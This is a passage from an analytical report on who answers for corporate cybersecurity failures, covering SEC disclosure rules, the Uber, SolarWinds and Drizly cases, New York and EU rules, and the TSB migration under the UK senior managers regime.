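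No regulator penalised an executive for the weak security. Two employees were convicted of insider trading because they worked out that Equifax had been breached and, before the public knew, bet that its share price would fall. One of them, Jun Ying, who ran computing for one of the business units, went to prison for four months. In 2020, prosecutors also charged four members of China's military with the theft, but none has stood trial.

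Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most of the states. Of this, $300 million was for a fund to compensate consumers. It also paid $149 million to settle with shareholders. Among other things, the FTC had accused Equifax of breaking a rule that requires financial companies to run a security programme and choose an employee to coordinate it. The company bears that duty, and the coordinator is not personally liable if the programme fails. The settlement also requires Equifax's board or one of its committees to certify every year that the company is complying with the order.

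### What the SEC made companies say

The SEC had issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011 and 2018, but companies interpreted it very differently. In July 2023 the agency adopted two specific requirements (SEC, 2023).

Companies file Form 8-K, a short report, when something important happens between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form requires a company to disclose any material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business.

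The second is Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. A company must describe in its annual report its processes, "if any," for managing material cybersecurity risks, how its board oversees those risks, and what part its managers play. The company should consider saying which positions or committees are responsible, what expertise those people have, and whether they report to the board.

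The words "if any" mean that Item 106 doesn't require a company to have any processes. The SEC wrote that its purpose was to inform investors, "not to influence whether and how companies manage their cybersecurity risk". OSHA's standard required BP to run a management system, whereas a company with no security programme can comply with Item 106 as long as it doesn't claim to have one.

The SEC had proposed stricter rules in March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters. It dropped or softened many of the details about managers.

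| Subject | Proposed in 2022 | Adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Any cybersecurity expertise on the board | Dropped |
| Head of security | Whether there is one, and to whom that person reports | Dropped as a separate item; covered only by the general description of who is responsible |
| Board discussions | How often they take place | How the board learns about the risks |
| State of the repair | Whether the company has fixed the problem | Dropped |
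| Minor incidents | Disclosed once they add up to something material | Dropped, but a series of related attacks counts as one incident |
| Time allowed to judge materiality | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | "Without unreasonable delay" |

Among the questions about managers, directors' expertise drew the most argument. Supporters of disclosure said that investors needed the information to vote on directors. Opponents replied that directors need broad judgement more than technical skill, that there were too few experts, and that hackers might target any director a company named as an expert. The SEC was persuaded that managers design and run effective security, and that directors can often oversee them without specialist knowledge, as they do with other technical subjects. This reasoning clearly treats cybersecurity as a managerial risk, though it also spares boards an awkward disclosure.

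The change to the item about the head of security is harder to defend. House Oversight's staff considered it central to the Equifax case that the security chief reported to a lawyer. The SEC thought it was enough for companies to describe the responsible positions, but a company can do that without disclosing who its security chief reports to.

### A breach at a dental chain

Suppose a publicly traded company runs 300 dental clinics and stores its patients' records with a cloud provider. On Monday 1 June the provider tells the company's security team that somebody has copied a database. Over the next week the team finds that the database contained the records of two million patients. This work is technical, and the four-day disclosure period has not started.

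The company's managers now have to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider the theft important. The finance director expects to spend $4 million on investigators and letters to patients, less than half a percent of the company's $900 million annual revenue, and thinks the matter is minor. The company's lawyer expects lawsuits and a visit from regulators. The head of the clinics thinks many patients will go elsewhere.

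The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold for disclosure, because an incident can damage a company's reputation or customer relations without an obvious financial cost. It also declined to exempt incidents involving records held on another company's computers, since a company could then avoid the rule by contracting out all its computing. If managers are unsure whether to disclose an incident, they should tell investors.

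The company decides on Thursday 11 June that the theft is material, so it must file with the SEC by Wednesday 17 June. It needn't explain how the thief got in or give technical details that would hinder the repair. If it doesn't yet know something the form asks for, it must say so and amend the filing within four business days of finding out. It can delay the filing only if the Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120 days, or longer if the SEC agrees.

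The head of security can't decide alone whether an incident is material, because the question is about investors and the business. But the rule doesn't assign the decision to anyone else. The company has the duty to file, and it chooses who decides. In its discussion of the rule, the SEC assumes that management or a board committee will decide, and it gives examples of unreasonable delay. One is directors putting off a meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather them. Another is a company rewriting its procedures in the middle of an attack so that reports reach senior managers later. Managers also can't wait until they know everything if they already know enough to see that the incident is material.

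If the dental company decides instead that the theft is immaterial, it files nothing under Item 1.05, and the public may never learn that anyone considered the question. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had suggested making companies disclose the main factors behind their materiality decisions, but even that would have covered only the incidents they reported.

By Smith's account, investigators briefed Equifax's senior leaders in detail on 17 August 2017, when they already knew that the hackers had probably stolen a large amount of personal data. If Item 1.05 had applied then and the managers had decided that day that the breach was material, Equifax would have had to file by 23 August. It announced the breach on 7 September, and its shares lost about a third of their value in just over a week. Ying had sold his shares on 28 August. An earlier filing would have spared investors some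 losses and removed Ying's opportunity to sell before the announcement, but it would still have come after the hackers took the data.

### What can be punished

A company can break either rule by failing to make a required disclosure or by saying something misleading, but not merely by being hacked or having poor security. Regulators may punish the poor security itself under other laws, as the FTC did with Equifax.

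The penalties for a late report are limited. If a company fails to file under Item 1.05, investors can't sue it for securities fraud on that ground alone, because the SEC added the item to a list of disclosures with a limited safe harbour. A company that files late also keeps its right to use a shorter form for selling new shares. The SEC can still bring a case over the missing report.

A misleading report carries a greater risk of liability. Companies asked to "furnish" these reports, which would have reduced their liability, but the SEC requires companies to "file" them. Investors who relied on a false statement in a filed report can sue under a provision that doesn't apply to furnished ones, and the safe harbour doesn't protect false statements. Managers who make such statements, or knowingly help make them, can also be liable under general securities fraud law. In its case against SolarWinds,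 the SEC also tested how far a security chief could be personally liable for a company's statements.

The SEC has also penalized misleading statements that companies made about breaches before the 2023 rules applied. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay a $4 million penalty for describing the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. The company, not the people who had approved the wording, paid the penalty.

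This gives managers a direct incentive to word disclosures carefully, but only an indirect one to improve security by, for example, renewing certificates. A manager who must describe the company's security to investors has to find out what it is, and may be embarrassed enough by the answer to improve it. The SEC said it wasn't trying to influence companies' security practices, but the companies that opposed Item 106 plainly expected it to do so. They complained that it would push them to model their security on the SEC's list.

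### The filings so far

In January 2024, a month after Item 1.05 took effect, Microsoft used it to report that hackers linked to Russia had read some of its senior leaders' emails. Microsoft said the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. Other companies filed similar reports, which puzzled investors because the item is only for material incidents. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. They could report others under Item 8.01, an optional heading for events a company thinks will interest investors.

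Companies seem to have followed Gerding's statement. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities associations, reports that companies had made about 50 filings on cyber incidents under Item 8.01 since the statement. It also reports that filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025.

The counts are too limited to support the associations' conclusion that the mandatory item is unnecessary because companies report incidents without it. They come from opponents of the rule, and they cover a period when the mandatory item existed, so some companies may have used the optional one because they feared being accused of hiding a material incident. The fall in Item 1.05 filings could also mean that companies stopped reporting immaterial incidents there, as Gerding had asked, or that managers became more willing to decide that incidents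 were immaterial. The counts can't show which explanation is right, because nobody outside a company sees the incidents it decides not to report.

For comparison, the SEC had estimated that companies would make about 200 filings a year under Item 1.05.

The evidence from before the rules is better. The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, compared with about 0.7% for disclosed attacks. This suggests that managers withheld the more serious attacks, which a voluntary system is supposed to encourage them to disclose.

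A 2018 study by He Li, Won Gyun No and Tawei Wang, which the SEC cites, found no evidence that companies' descriptions of their cyber risks gave attackers a "roadmap". The SEC acknowledges that such studies examined voluntary disclosures and the earlier guidance, so their findings may not apply to mandatory disclosures.

### The campaign for repeal

In May 2025, the same five associations filed a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* asking the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. In April 2026, they repeated the request and also asked the SEC to abolish Item 106.

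The associations' best argument is that a bank may have to announce an attack while it is still fighting it, which can alert other criminals to a weakness and use up the time of people who should be repairing it. Banks already report incidents confidentially to the government under at least ten federal requirements, so the authorities can help without the public knowing. The associations also say that the Attorney General's exception is too narrow and too slow to be useful, especially for small companies, which have to request it within four business days of deciding that an attack is material.

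Criminals have also used the rule against their victims. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had failed to file under Item 1.05. The complaint had no basis because the item had not yet taken effect, but the threat of a complaint may work better on a company that has missed a deadline.

Some of the associations' other points are weaker. SIFMA and its partners object that companies must commit themselves early to statements about the "remediation status" of an incident, but the SEC dropped that requirement in 2023. They also say that Item 106 has produced near-identical descriptions that are of little use to investors but help hackers plan attacks. That could be true of an occasional detail, such as the title of an officer whom a hacker might impersonate, but descriptions too generic to help investors are unlikely to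 help hackers much.

They also argue that Item 106 gives one risk more prominence than others that may matter as much. In December 2025, they point out, SEC chairman Paul Atkins declined to require specific disclosures about AI because he said the general rules already cover whatever is material. They say this reasoning, if correct, also applies to cybersecurity. Their argument depends on the general rules having worked, but the SEC adopted Items 1.05 and 106 because it had concluded after twelve years of guidance that they hadn't.

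If the SEC won't repeal the rules, the associations want it to narrow them so that companies report only incidents that cause actual harm and seriously disrupt the business, a test borrowed from banking regulation. That test would suit a bank whose payment system stops working, but it would fit Equifax's case poorly because the company's business kept running while the hackers copied 147 million people's records.

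### What investors would lose

Investors who supported the rules told the SEC that disclosures had been "scattered and unpredictable", so they couldn't compare one company's security with another's. They wanted to learn of a serious breach at roughly the same time as everyone else. When a company stays silent for weeks, its shares trade at the wrong price, and the hackers or employees who know about the breach profit. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported both the incident reports and the descriptions of governance, but asked the SEC to reconsider the item on directors' expertise.

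The associations reply that the general rules, including the ban on misleading statements, would still protect investors. But that ban mostly applies when a company says something. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over omissions that make a company's statements misleading. Without Item 1.05, managers who discovered a material breach in the first week of a quarter could often wait until the next regular report to disclose it. They would still decide whether the breach was material, but that decision would not set a deadline for disclosure.

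A reasonable compromise would be to keep the four-day deadline but make it easier to delay a filing during an attack. In 2023 the SEC refused to let companies wait until they had contained an attack. It reasoned that a filing needn't include details that hackers could exploit, and that investors' need for prompt news justified the remaining risk. Capping the delay at a couple of weeks would keep investors from waiting long, and the company could tell the SEC privately in the meantime.

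### The review of Regulation S-K

*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* announced a review of the whole regulation in January 2026. Atkins said the regulation currently leads companies to disclose a great deal of immaterial information along with material information, and he invited comments until 13 April. The associations' letter was one of the responses.

The SEC began with executive pay, proposing on 13 November 2026 what WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls the most comprehensive revision of those rules since 2006. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 106. It could still affect what investors learn after a breach. Most companies now disclose the pay of five executives, and the proposal would reduce the number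 to two, the chief executive and the chief financial officer. At a company organised like Equifax, investors would no longer see whether the lawyer in charge of security had lost a bonus.

The law firm Hunton expects the SEC to issue a separate proposal on the "rationalization" of disclosure, and lists cybersecurity among its possible topics. The SEC would have to publish the proposal, take comments and vote again before it could repeal either item. Until then, managers who discover a serious breach have to decide whether it is material, and have four business days to tell investors if it is.

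## The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

The SEC's 2023 rules let each company decide which executive answers for its security. In the two best-known American cases, the authorities acted against the head of security, usually called the chief information security officer or CISO. Prosecutors charged Joe Sullivan of Uber, and the SEC sued Tim Brown of SolarWinds. Neither company's chief executive was a defendant in those cases.

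### What Sullivan hid

Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crimes, joined Uber in 2015. The FTC was already investigating the company over a 2014 breach, in which a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their work. In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) writes that Sullivan worked closely on Uber's defence, giving FTC staff a presentation about the company's security, supervising at least two official statements to the agency, and testifying about encryption.

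On 14 November 2016, ten days after that testimony, Sullivan learned that hackers had breached Uber again in much the same way. They had got into its private GitHub account, found the same kind of key in the code and downloaded unencrypted data, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

Uber's bug bounty programme paid outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Sullivan's team used it to pay the hackers $100,000, ten times the programme's usual maximum, in return for deleting the data and signing a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research and did not mention the downloading. Sullivan falsely told other employees that Uber's general counsel knew about all this. He and his team realised that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions" to the FTC, and he kept approving statements that the stored data was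 encrypted.

Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data, and left out how much Uber had paid. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

### Why the crime was concealment

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony. To convict him of obstruction, the jury had to find that he knew of the investigation and corruptly tried to obstruct it. To convict him of misprision, it had to find that the hackers had committed a felony and that he knew this and hid it.

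Neither offence depends on how well Uber protected its data, so the jury did not have to decide who was to blame for leaving keys in the code a second time, or whether Uber had spent enough on preventing it. Prosecutors could charge the cover-up under two existing offences, but they would have struggled to find a charge for the leak itself, because federal law has no general crime of running a company's security badly.

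Sullivan argued on appeal that the non-disclosure agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. McKeown replied that the hackers needed permission at the time of access. Otherwise, she said, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company authorize the access retroactively.

He also argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges didn't settle that question, because Uber admittedly had such a duty, and under federal law a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence is also guilty of it. They were certain that any jury that thought Sullivan had withheld the information must also have thought he made Uber withhold it. An executive can therefore risk prison by making his firm break a duty that only the firm has. The appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025, and the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026)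 records that it refused to hear his case in June 2026.

Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick gave Sullivan three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. According to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023), Orrick said that Sullivan "got a break" because the case was so unusual. The Daily Journal's *Uber security chief gets probation, fine for hiding breach* (2023) reports that he added that similar offences would lead to prison in future.

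### What the chief executive knew

Travis Kalanick ran Uber at the time of the hack. Sullivan told him about it within a day or so, and later told him that the hackers had signed. In a text message that prosecutors quoted in their 2020 complaint, Kalanick discussed handling the hack as a bug bounty and wrote that "resources can be flexible in order to put this to bed".

Accounts differ on how much more he knew. ASIS International, an association of security managers, reported that Sullivan played down the hack's severity to him. According to The Record, dozens of CISOs argued that Kalanick and an Uber lawyer, Craig Clark, who both knew about the incident, had made Sullivan a scapegoat. Prosecutors gave Clark immunity for his testimony and never charged Kalanick, who wrote to the judge in support of Sullivan.

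On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued that he could hardly have caused Uber's silence if he had told Kalanick, the chief executive. The judges dismissed this in a footnote, writing that the argument had no basis in law and didn't cover everything Sullivan had hidden. Telling the chief executive is therefore a poor defence for a security chief who then helps to mislead a regulator.

The complaint about scapegoating is partly fair. Sullivan approved the misleading statements to the FTC and lied to Khosrowshahi, and the appeal judgment does not describe Kalanick doing anything similar. But Kalanick was willing to spend money to keep the hack quiet while the FTC was investigating Uber. He also had the power to order its disclosure, so prosecutors would have looked at him first if they had been seeking the most senior person who could have stopped the concealment.

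Uber itself paid $148 million to settle with the states in 2018. The FTC withdrew from its agreement with the company and wrote a stricter one. Uber also settled with federal prosecutors, accepting responsibility for hiding the breach and cooperating in the case against Sullivan.

### The case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that companies use to manage their computer networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to one of its products, Orion, and about 18,000 customers, including the US government, used the compromised software. SolarWinds learned of the attack in December 2020.

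In June 2023, SEC staff formally warned SolarWinds's chief financial officer and Brown that it might recommend charges against them. That October, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown but not the chief financial officer. It was the agency's first cybersecurity case against an individual CISO, as the lawyers Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues note in *SolarWinds Dismissed*. Brown was a vice president at the time of the attack and became CISO only afterwards.

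Much of the case rested on a Security Statement on SolarWinds's website, in which the company said that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees access only to the systems they needed. In an internal 2018 presentation, Brown had written that the company's security left it in "a very vulnerable state for our critical assets". The SEC argued that the difference between this assessment and the public statement amounted to fraud.

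### The July 2024 ruling

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so he did not decide whether Brown had lied.

| SEC's claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement was fraudulent | Survived | The SEC had plausibly alleged that practice on passwords and access was very different from the statement |
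| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts were fraudulent | Dismissed | They were "puffery", praise too vague for an investor to rely on |
| Warnings about cyber risk in filings before the attack were misleading | Dismissed | The warnings were already stark enough |
| The December 2020 filings about the attack were misleading | Dismissed | The company was still investigating, and the SEC was judging it with hindsight |
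| SolarWinds lacked proper internal accounting controls | Dismissed | These controls concern financial transactions, not cybersecurity |
| SolarWinds lacked proper procedures for passing incidents up to managers | Dismissed | Two misclassified incidents did not prove a systemic failure |

Engelmayer let the fraud claim proceed against Brown as well as the company, finding that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown knew the real state of SolarWinds' security or was reckless about it. Brown had also allegedly helped to promote the statement, according to Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. SolarWinds had written the statement mainly for customers, but the judge treated it as part of the information available to investors.

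The claim about accounting controls was more ambitious. Since 1977, American law has required publicly traded companies to keep "internal accounting controls" that, among other things, allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' software and networks were its most important assets, so letting hackers reach them through weak passwords broke this law. If the judge had agreed, poor security would have been an offence for any publicly traded company, whatever it had told investors. The SEC would also have gained a power over companies' security that its disclosure rules don't give it.

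Engelmayer's reading seems right. The word "accounting" has to limit which controls are covered, and a firewall doesn't help anyone keep accurate books. But the SEC had been using the wider reading to obtain settlements. In June 2024, a month before the ruling, the printing company R.R. Donnelley agreed to pay about $2.1 million in a case that relied partly on that reading.

### Why the SEC gave up

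Brown and SolarWinds asked the judge in April 2025 to decide the remaining claim without a trial. By then the SEC had made damaging concessions. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, it agreed in a joint statement of facts that during the relevant period SolarWinds had enforced password complexity, granted access based on people's roles and tested its software for vulnerabilities. The two sides told the judge in July that they had a settlement in principle, but never completed it.

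On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it can't sue again over the same conduct. In the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claim against the government for their legal costs, and neither paid a penalty. The agency's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says the SEC made the decision in "the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

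Two plausible explanations remain, and both probably contributed. The evidence had turned out weaker than the complaint suggested, and the SEC's leadership had changed with the new administration, which preferred to pursue plainer kinds of fraud. Because the SEC chose not to explain its decision, a CISO can't safely conclude that it has given up on suing people in Brown's position. The 2024 ruling on the Security Statement also still stands, though other judges don't have to follow it.

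Brown had spent just over two years as a defendant in a fraud case. In 2022, SolarWinds had separately agreed to a $26 million settlement with shareholders.

### Three rules that reach higher

Sullivan and Brown faced legal action over what they said or hid. Regulators in Washington, New York and Brussels have since tried to hold chief executives and boards accountable for security itself.

The first attempt concerned Drizly, an alcohol delivery company that Uber bought in 2021. In 2020 a hacker stole the details of about 2.5 million Drizly customers, again by finding cloud keys in code on GitHub. The hacker got in through the account of an executive. Drizly had given the executive access for a one-day event two years earlier and never revoked it. Drizly already had a warning in 2018, when an employee posted its cloud keys publicly and outsiders used its servers to mine cryptocurrency.

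The FTC brought its case against both Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. It alleged that he had hired senior executives for other parts of the business but nobody at that level to run security. The FTC completed its order in January 2023, and it applies to Rellas personally for ten years, even if he changes jobs. If he becomes the chief executive or majority owner of a company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, or a senior officer responsible for its security, he must make sure it has a security programme. He paid no fine, but he could face one for breaking the order.

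Christine Wilson, one of the four commissioners who voted, objected to naming Rellas. She thought that chief executives have to divide their attention among many risks and that the FTC was substituting its judgement for theirs. Her colleagues Lina Khan and Alvaro Bedoya answered that running a large company doesn't excuse putting its legal duties behind other priorities. Wilson's objection resembles the coal associations' argument in Blankenship's appeal, but it has more force here because no specific standard set how senior Rellas's head of security had to be. The mild remedy partly makes up for this, since an order to do better next time is easier to justify than a prison sentence when the original duty was vague.

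Part 500, the cybersecurity rule of New York's financial regulator, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. Since April 2024, each company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO must both sign an annual notice. If the company materially complied during the previous year, they certify that it did. If it didn't, they must acknowledge this, list the requirements it missed and give a timetable for meeting them. They must have evidence for what they sign, and the company must keep that evidence for five years.

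Before the change, one senior officer's signature was enough, so a chief executive could leave it to the head of security. Now the chief executive must also sign, so he has to ask what he is signing. Signers of New York's form must also list known defects, whereas a vice president at Challenger's contractor could endorse the boosters without mentioning the O-rings because nothing required him to list them. Companies have still been the ones to pay the penalties. The cruise operator Carnival, which held a New York insurance licence, paid $5 million in 2022, partly over improper certifications, and none of its executives paid anything.

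The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, makes boards responsible for cybersecurity. Article 20 covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Their "management bodies" must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. National law must also allow these bodies to be held liable when the organisation breaks the directive's security requirements. In the most important sectors, if a company ignores orders to fix its security, the authorities can ask for its chief executive to be banned from managing it until it complies.

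Article 20 is the clearest managerial classification of the three, because it places the duty on directors before anything goes wrong and doesn't depend on a false statement. Its weakness is that each country decides what "liable" means. In Germany, where the law took effect in December 2025, directors who fail in this duty owe compensation to their own company under ordinary company law, so the company would have to sue its current or recent directors. Most countries also missed the 2024 deadline, so courts have had little time to decide what counts as adequate oversight.

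### Accountability without authority

A common objection to pursuing CISOs is that they don't control the things they would be punished for. A CISO can report that 3,000 computers need replacing, but the finance director decides whether to replace them, and the head of computing decides when. Equifax's security staff depended on another department in this way.

Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2025) gives some support to this. Only 29% of the CISOs surveyed thought their budget was adequate, compared with 41% of board members. Splunk sells security software, so it gains if companies think they spend too little on security. Most department heads would also like more money, so the 29% may have little to do with security in particular. The difference between the two groups is more useful, because it suggests that some directors don't know their security chief considers the budget too small.

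The objection fits Brown's case better than Sullivan's. Sullivan was a senior executive who had also become Uber's deputy general counsel, and he didn't need any of his budget to tell the FTC the truth. Brown couldn't make SolarWinds spend more on access controls, and he had reported how vulnerable the company was. However, the claim that survived against him was about promoting a statement he allegedly knew to be wrong, and a vice president can refuse to do that, even if refusing is unpleasant.

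New York's regulator faced the same problem when it revised Part 500. It first proposed that a CISO must be able to direct enough resources to run the security programme. Companies objected that CISOs don't usually control the whole firm's spending, and the regulator dropped the requirement. The final rule makes the board confirm that management has provided enough resources. This gives the duty to the people with the power to fulfil it, but the CISO still signs a certificate about systems that others pay for.

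The second signature gives the CISO some bargaining power in return. A chief executive who wants a clean certificate needs the CISO's agreement, so a CISO can say in January that she won't sign in April unless the company fixes its remote log-ins. Her bargaining power depends on how easily the company could replace her, and a CISO who is afraid of losing her salary may well sign anyway.

### Will security chiefs write less down?

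Brown's presentation was the kind of frank warning that a company should want from its head of security, and the SEC used it as evidence that he knew the public statement was false. The more serious worry is that other security chiefs could conclude that they should write vaguer presentations. Hagan's colleagues at JPMorgan gave him similar advice about email, even though nobody had sued any of them at that point.

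Security chiefs say they are worried. Orrick received 186 letters before sentencing Sullivan, and more than 50 CISOs had signed one of them. Many warned that the case would have a chilling effect on the profession, The Record reports. In a 2024 Proofpoint survey of 1,600 CISOs, 66% were concerned about personal, financial or legal liability in their jobs. BlackFog surveyed 400 senior technology staff in Britain and the United States the same year, and 70% said that stories of CISOs being held personally liable had made them think worse of the job. About a third saw a no-win situation, in which reporting failures causes trouble inside the company and not reporting them risks prosecution.

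Proofpoint and BlackFog both sell security products to the people they surveyed, so they have a reason to publish findings that flatter or alarm those customers. More importantly, both surveys measured how people felt. To know whether reports had become less frank, someone would need to compare what CISOs wrote to their superiors before and after the SEC sued Brown. Neither survey did this, and it would be hard to do because companies rarely show outsiders their internal warnings.

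The reply to the objection is that neither man faced legal action for being candid. Sullivan was convicted of hiding a breach from a regulator, which gives other CISOs a good reason to report theirs. The SEC's claim against Brown depended on a contradiction between what he wrote privately and what the company told the public, and an honest public statement would have removed that contradiction.

This argument is mostly convincing about Sullivan but less so about Brown, because a company can remove a contradiction between its public security statements and an internal presentation by changing either one. Marketing staff, lawyers and the chief executive all have a say in the public statements, while the CISO can tone down the presentation alone in five minutes. A rule that penalizes only the CISO therefore encourages toning down the presentation, which is easier but more harmful.

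Rules that also hold a CISO's superiors accountable should improve her incentives. If directors must oversee security and can be liable for it, a CISO protects herself by warning them in writing, because they then have to act or explain why they didn't. The directors may prefer not to be warned, but a board with a legal duty of oversight can't easily defend itself by saying it never asked. New York's rules also help by letting a company admit non-compliance. The company may still be penalized for the failings it lists, but its CISO can report them truthfully without having to accuse the chief executive of signing a false form.

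## Named managers in British banks: the TSB computer migration

New York's rule requires two executives to sign for their company's cybersecurity once a year. British banks have to go further and record in advance which senior person is responsible for each part of the business. In April 2023 this system led to a fine of £81,620 for Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the high-street bank TSB. When TSB moved to a new computer platform five years earlier, many customers couldn't get at their money.

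### Responsibility on paper

HBOS, one of Britain's biggest banks, failed in 2008. Regulators took action against one executive in 2012, the head of its corporate lending division. They later gathered more than 2 million documents about the roles of other senior managers, but closed those investigations without acting against anyone, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2022), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The evidence may have been weak for several reasons, but investigators have a harder job when they must establish, years later, who was in charge of what.

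A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which is Thompson's problem of many hands. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 7 March 2016. Parliament later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

Regulators must approve senior managers before they start. The bank gives the regulators a statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map showing how the statements fit together, so that every area has someone accountable for it. The bank must also certify every year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs. This certification covers people, unlike the certifications by Challenger's contractor and New York's companies, which covered equipment or controls.

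Senior managers have two relevant personal duties. A conduct rule requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. Under a statutory "duty of responsibility", a manager is guilty of misconduct if the bank breaks a rule in the area he is responsible for and he didn't take the steps that someone in his position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Regulators can then impose any fine they think appropriate.

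Under the rules Parliament passed in 2013, a senior manager would have been guilty unless he could satisfy the regulator that he had taken reasonable steps. Banks objected, and Parliament removed this reversed burden of proof in 2016, before it took effect. Regulators therefore have to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The original rule had some merit, because the manager usually knows best what he did and why. But it would also have punished people who had behaved sensibly but kept poor notes.

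The British standard is more lenient than the American *Park* doctrine, under which an officer can be guilty because he had the power to prevent an offence. But it is stricter than the law Blankenship's prosecutors had to use, because regulators don't have to prove that a manager broke a rule willfully.

### One weekend in April

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB to a version of its own platform. Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new version with the help of 85 other suppliers. No major British bank had attempted a move of this scale and complexity, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. SABIS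 had never managed British subcontractors, and once the customers' data had moved, it would be practically impossible to go back.

TSB planned the move for November 2017 but fell behind. On 20 September it decided to draw up a new plan. Nine days later, almost a month before the board approved that plan, it announced that the move would take place in the first quarter of 2018. TSB soon fell behind on the new plan too, and tests that should have run one after another ran at the same time.

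The new platform had two data centres that were meant to run together, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB intended to test both under a heavy load, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Nobody documented the decision or took it to the committees in charge of the project. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) states that TSB considered this "a purely technical decision", and that the full test would probably have found a fault that later cut customers off from internet and mobile banking. In the other cases, people mostly argued about whether a failure was technical or managerial after it had happened. At TSB, the technical label affected who made a decision about risk before the failure, by keeping it from the managers who should have made it.

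The move took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the systems around it failed. Customers who couldn't log in overloaded the bank's phone lines, and those who couldn't get through queued in branches, where the computers were also slow. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million of TSB's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

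### The supplier's letter

Abarca's job description made him accountable for TSB's computing and for designing and managing the migration, and responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB's register of major risks named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* points out that the PRA's findings against him essentially start from these documents. The PRA could examine what he had done about the risk without first having to establish that it was his.

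He also knew the supplier, SABIS, because he had run its Spanish company until he joined TSB in 2015. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) does not accuse him of favouring SABIS, but it repeatedly states that the outsourcing rules apply equally when the supplier belongs to the same group.

Abarca asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would perform as promised. On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm that they were ready, and by the next day three had done so. SABIS then wrote to Abarca that some tests remained, but "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth supplier's confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its option to keep a copy of the Lloyds system.

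On 17 April Abarca told the board in a signed statement that SABIS was prepared. The statement's only paragraph on this repeated SABIS's expectation that it would finish its work in time, and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers included a 972-page memo but not the letter.

The PRA decided that SABIS's letter and the suppliers' confirmations were partly "statements of good intention or expectation", not statements about finished work. Its criticisms imply at least four steps that Abarca should have taken, although it did not publish a checklist.

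| What Abarca relied on | What was wrong with it | What would have been reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| SABIS's letter of 5 April | It described tests that SABIS had not finished | Get an updated letter before the board's decision on 18 April |
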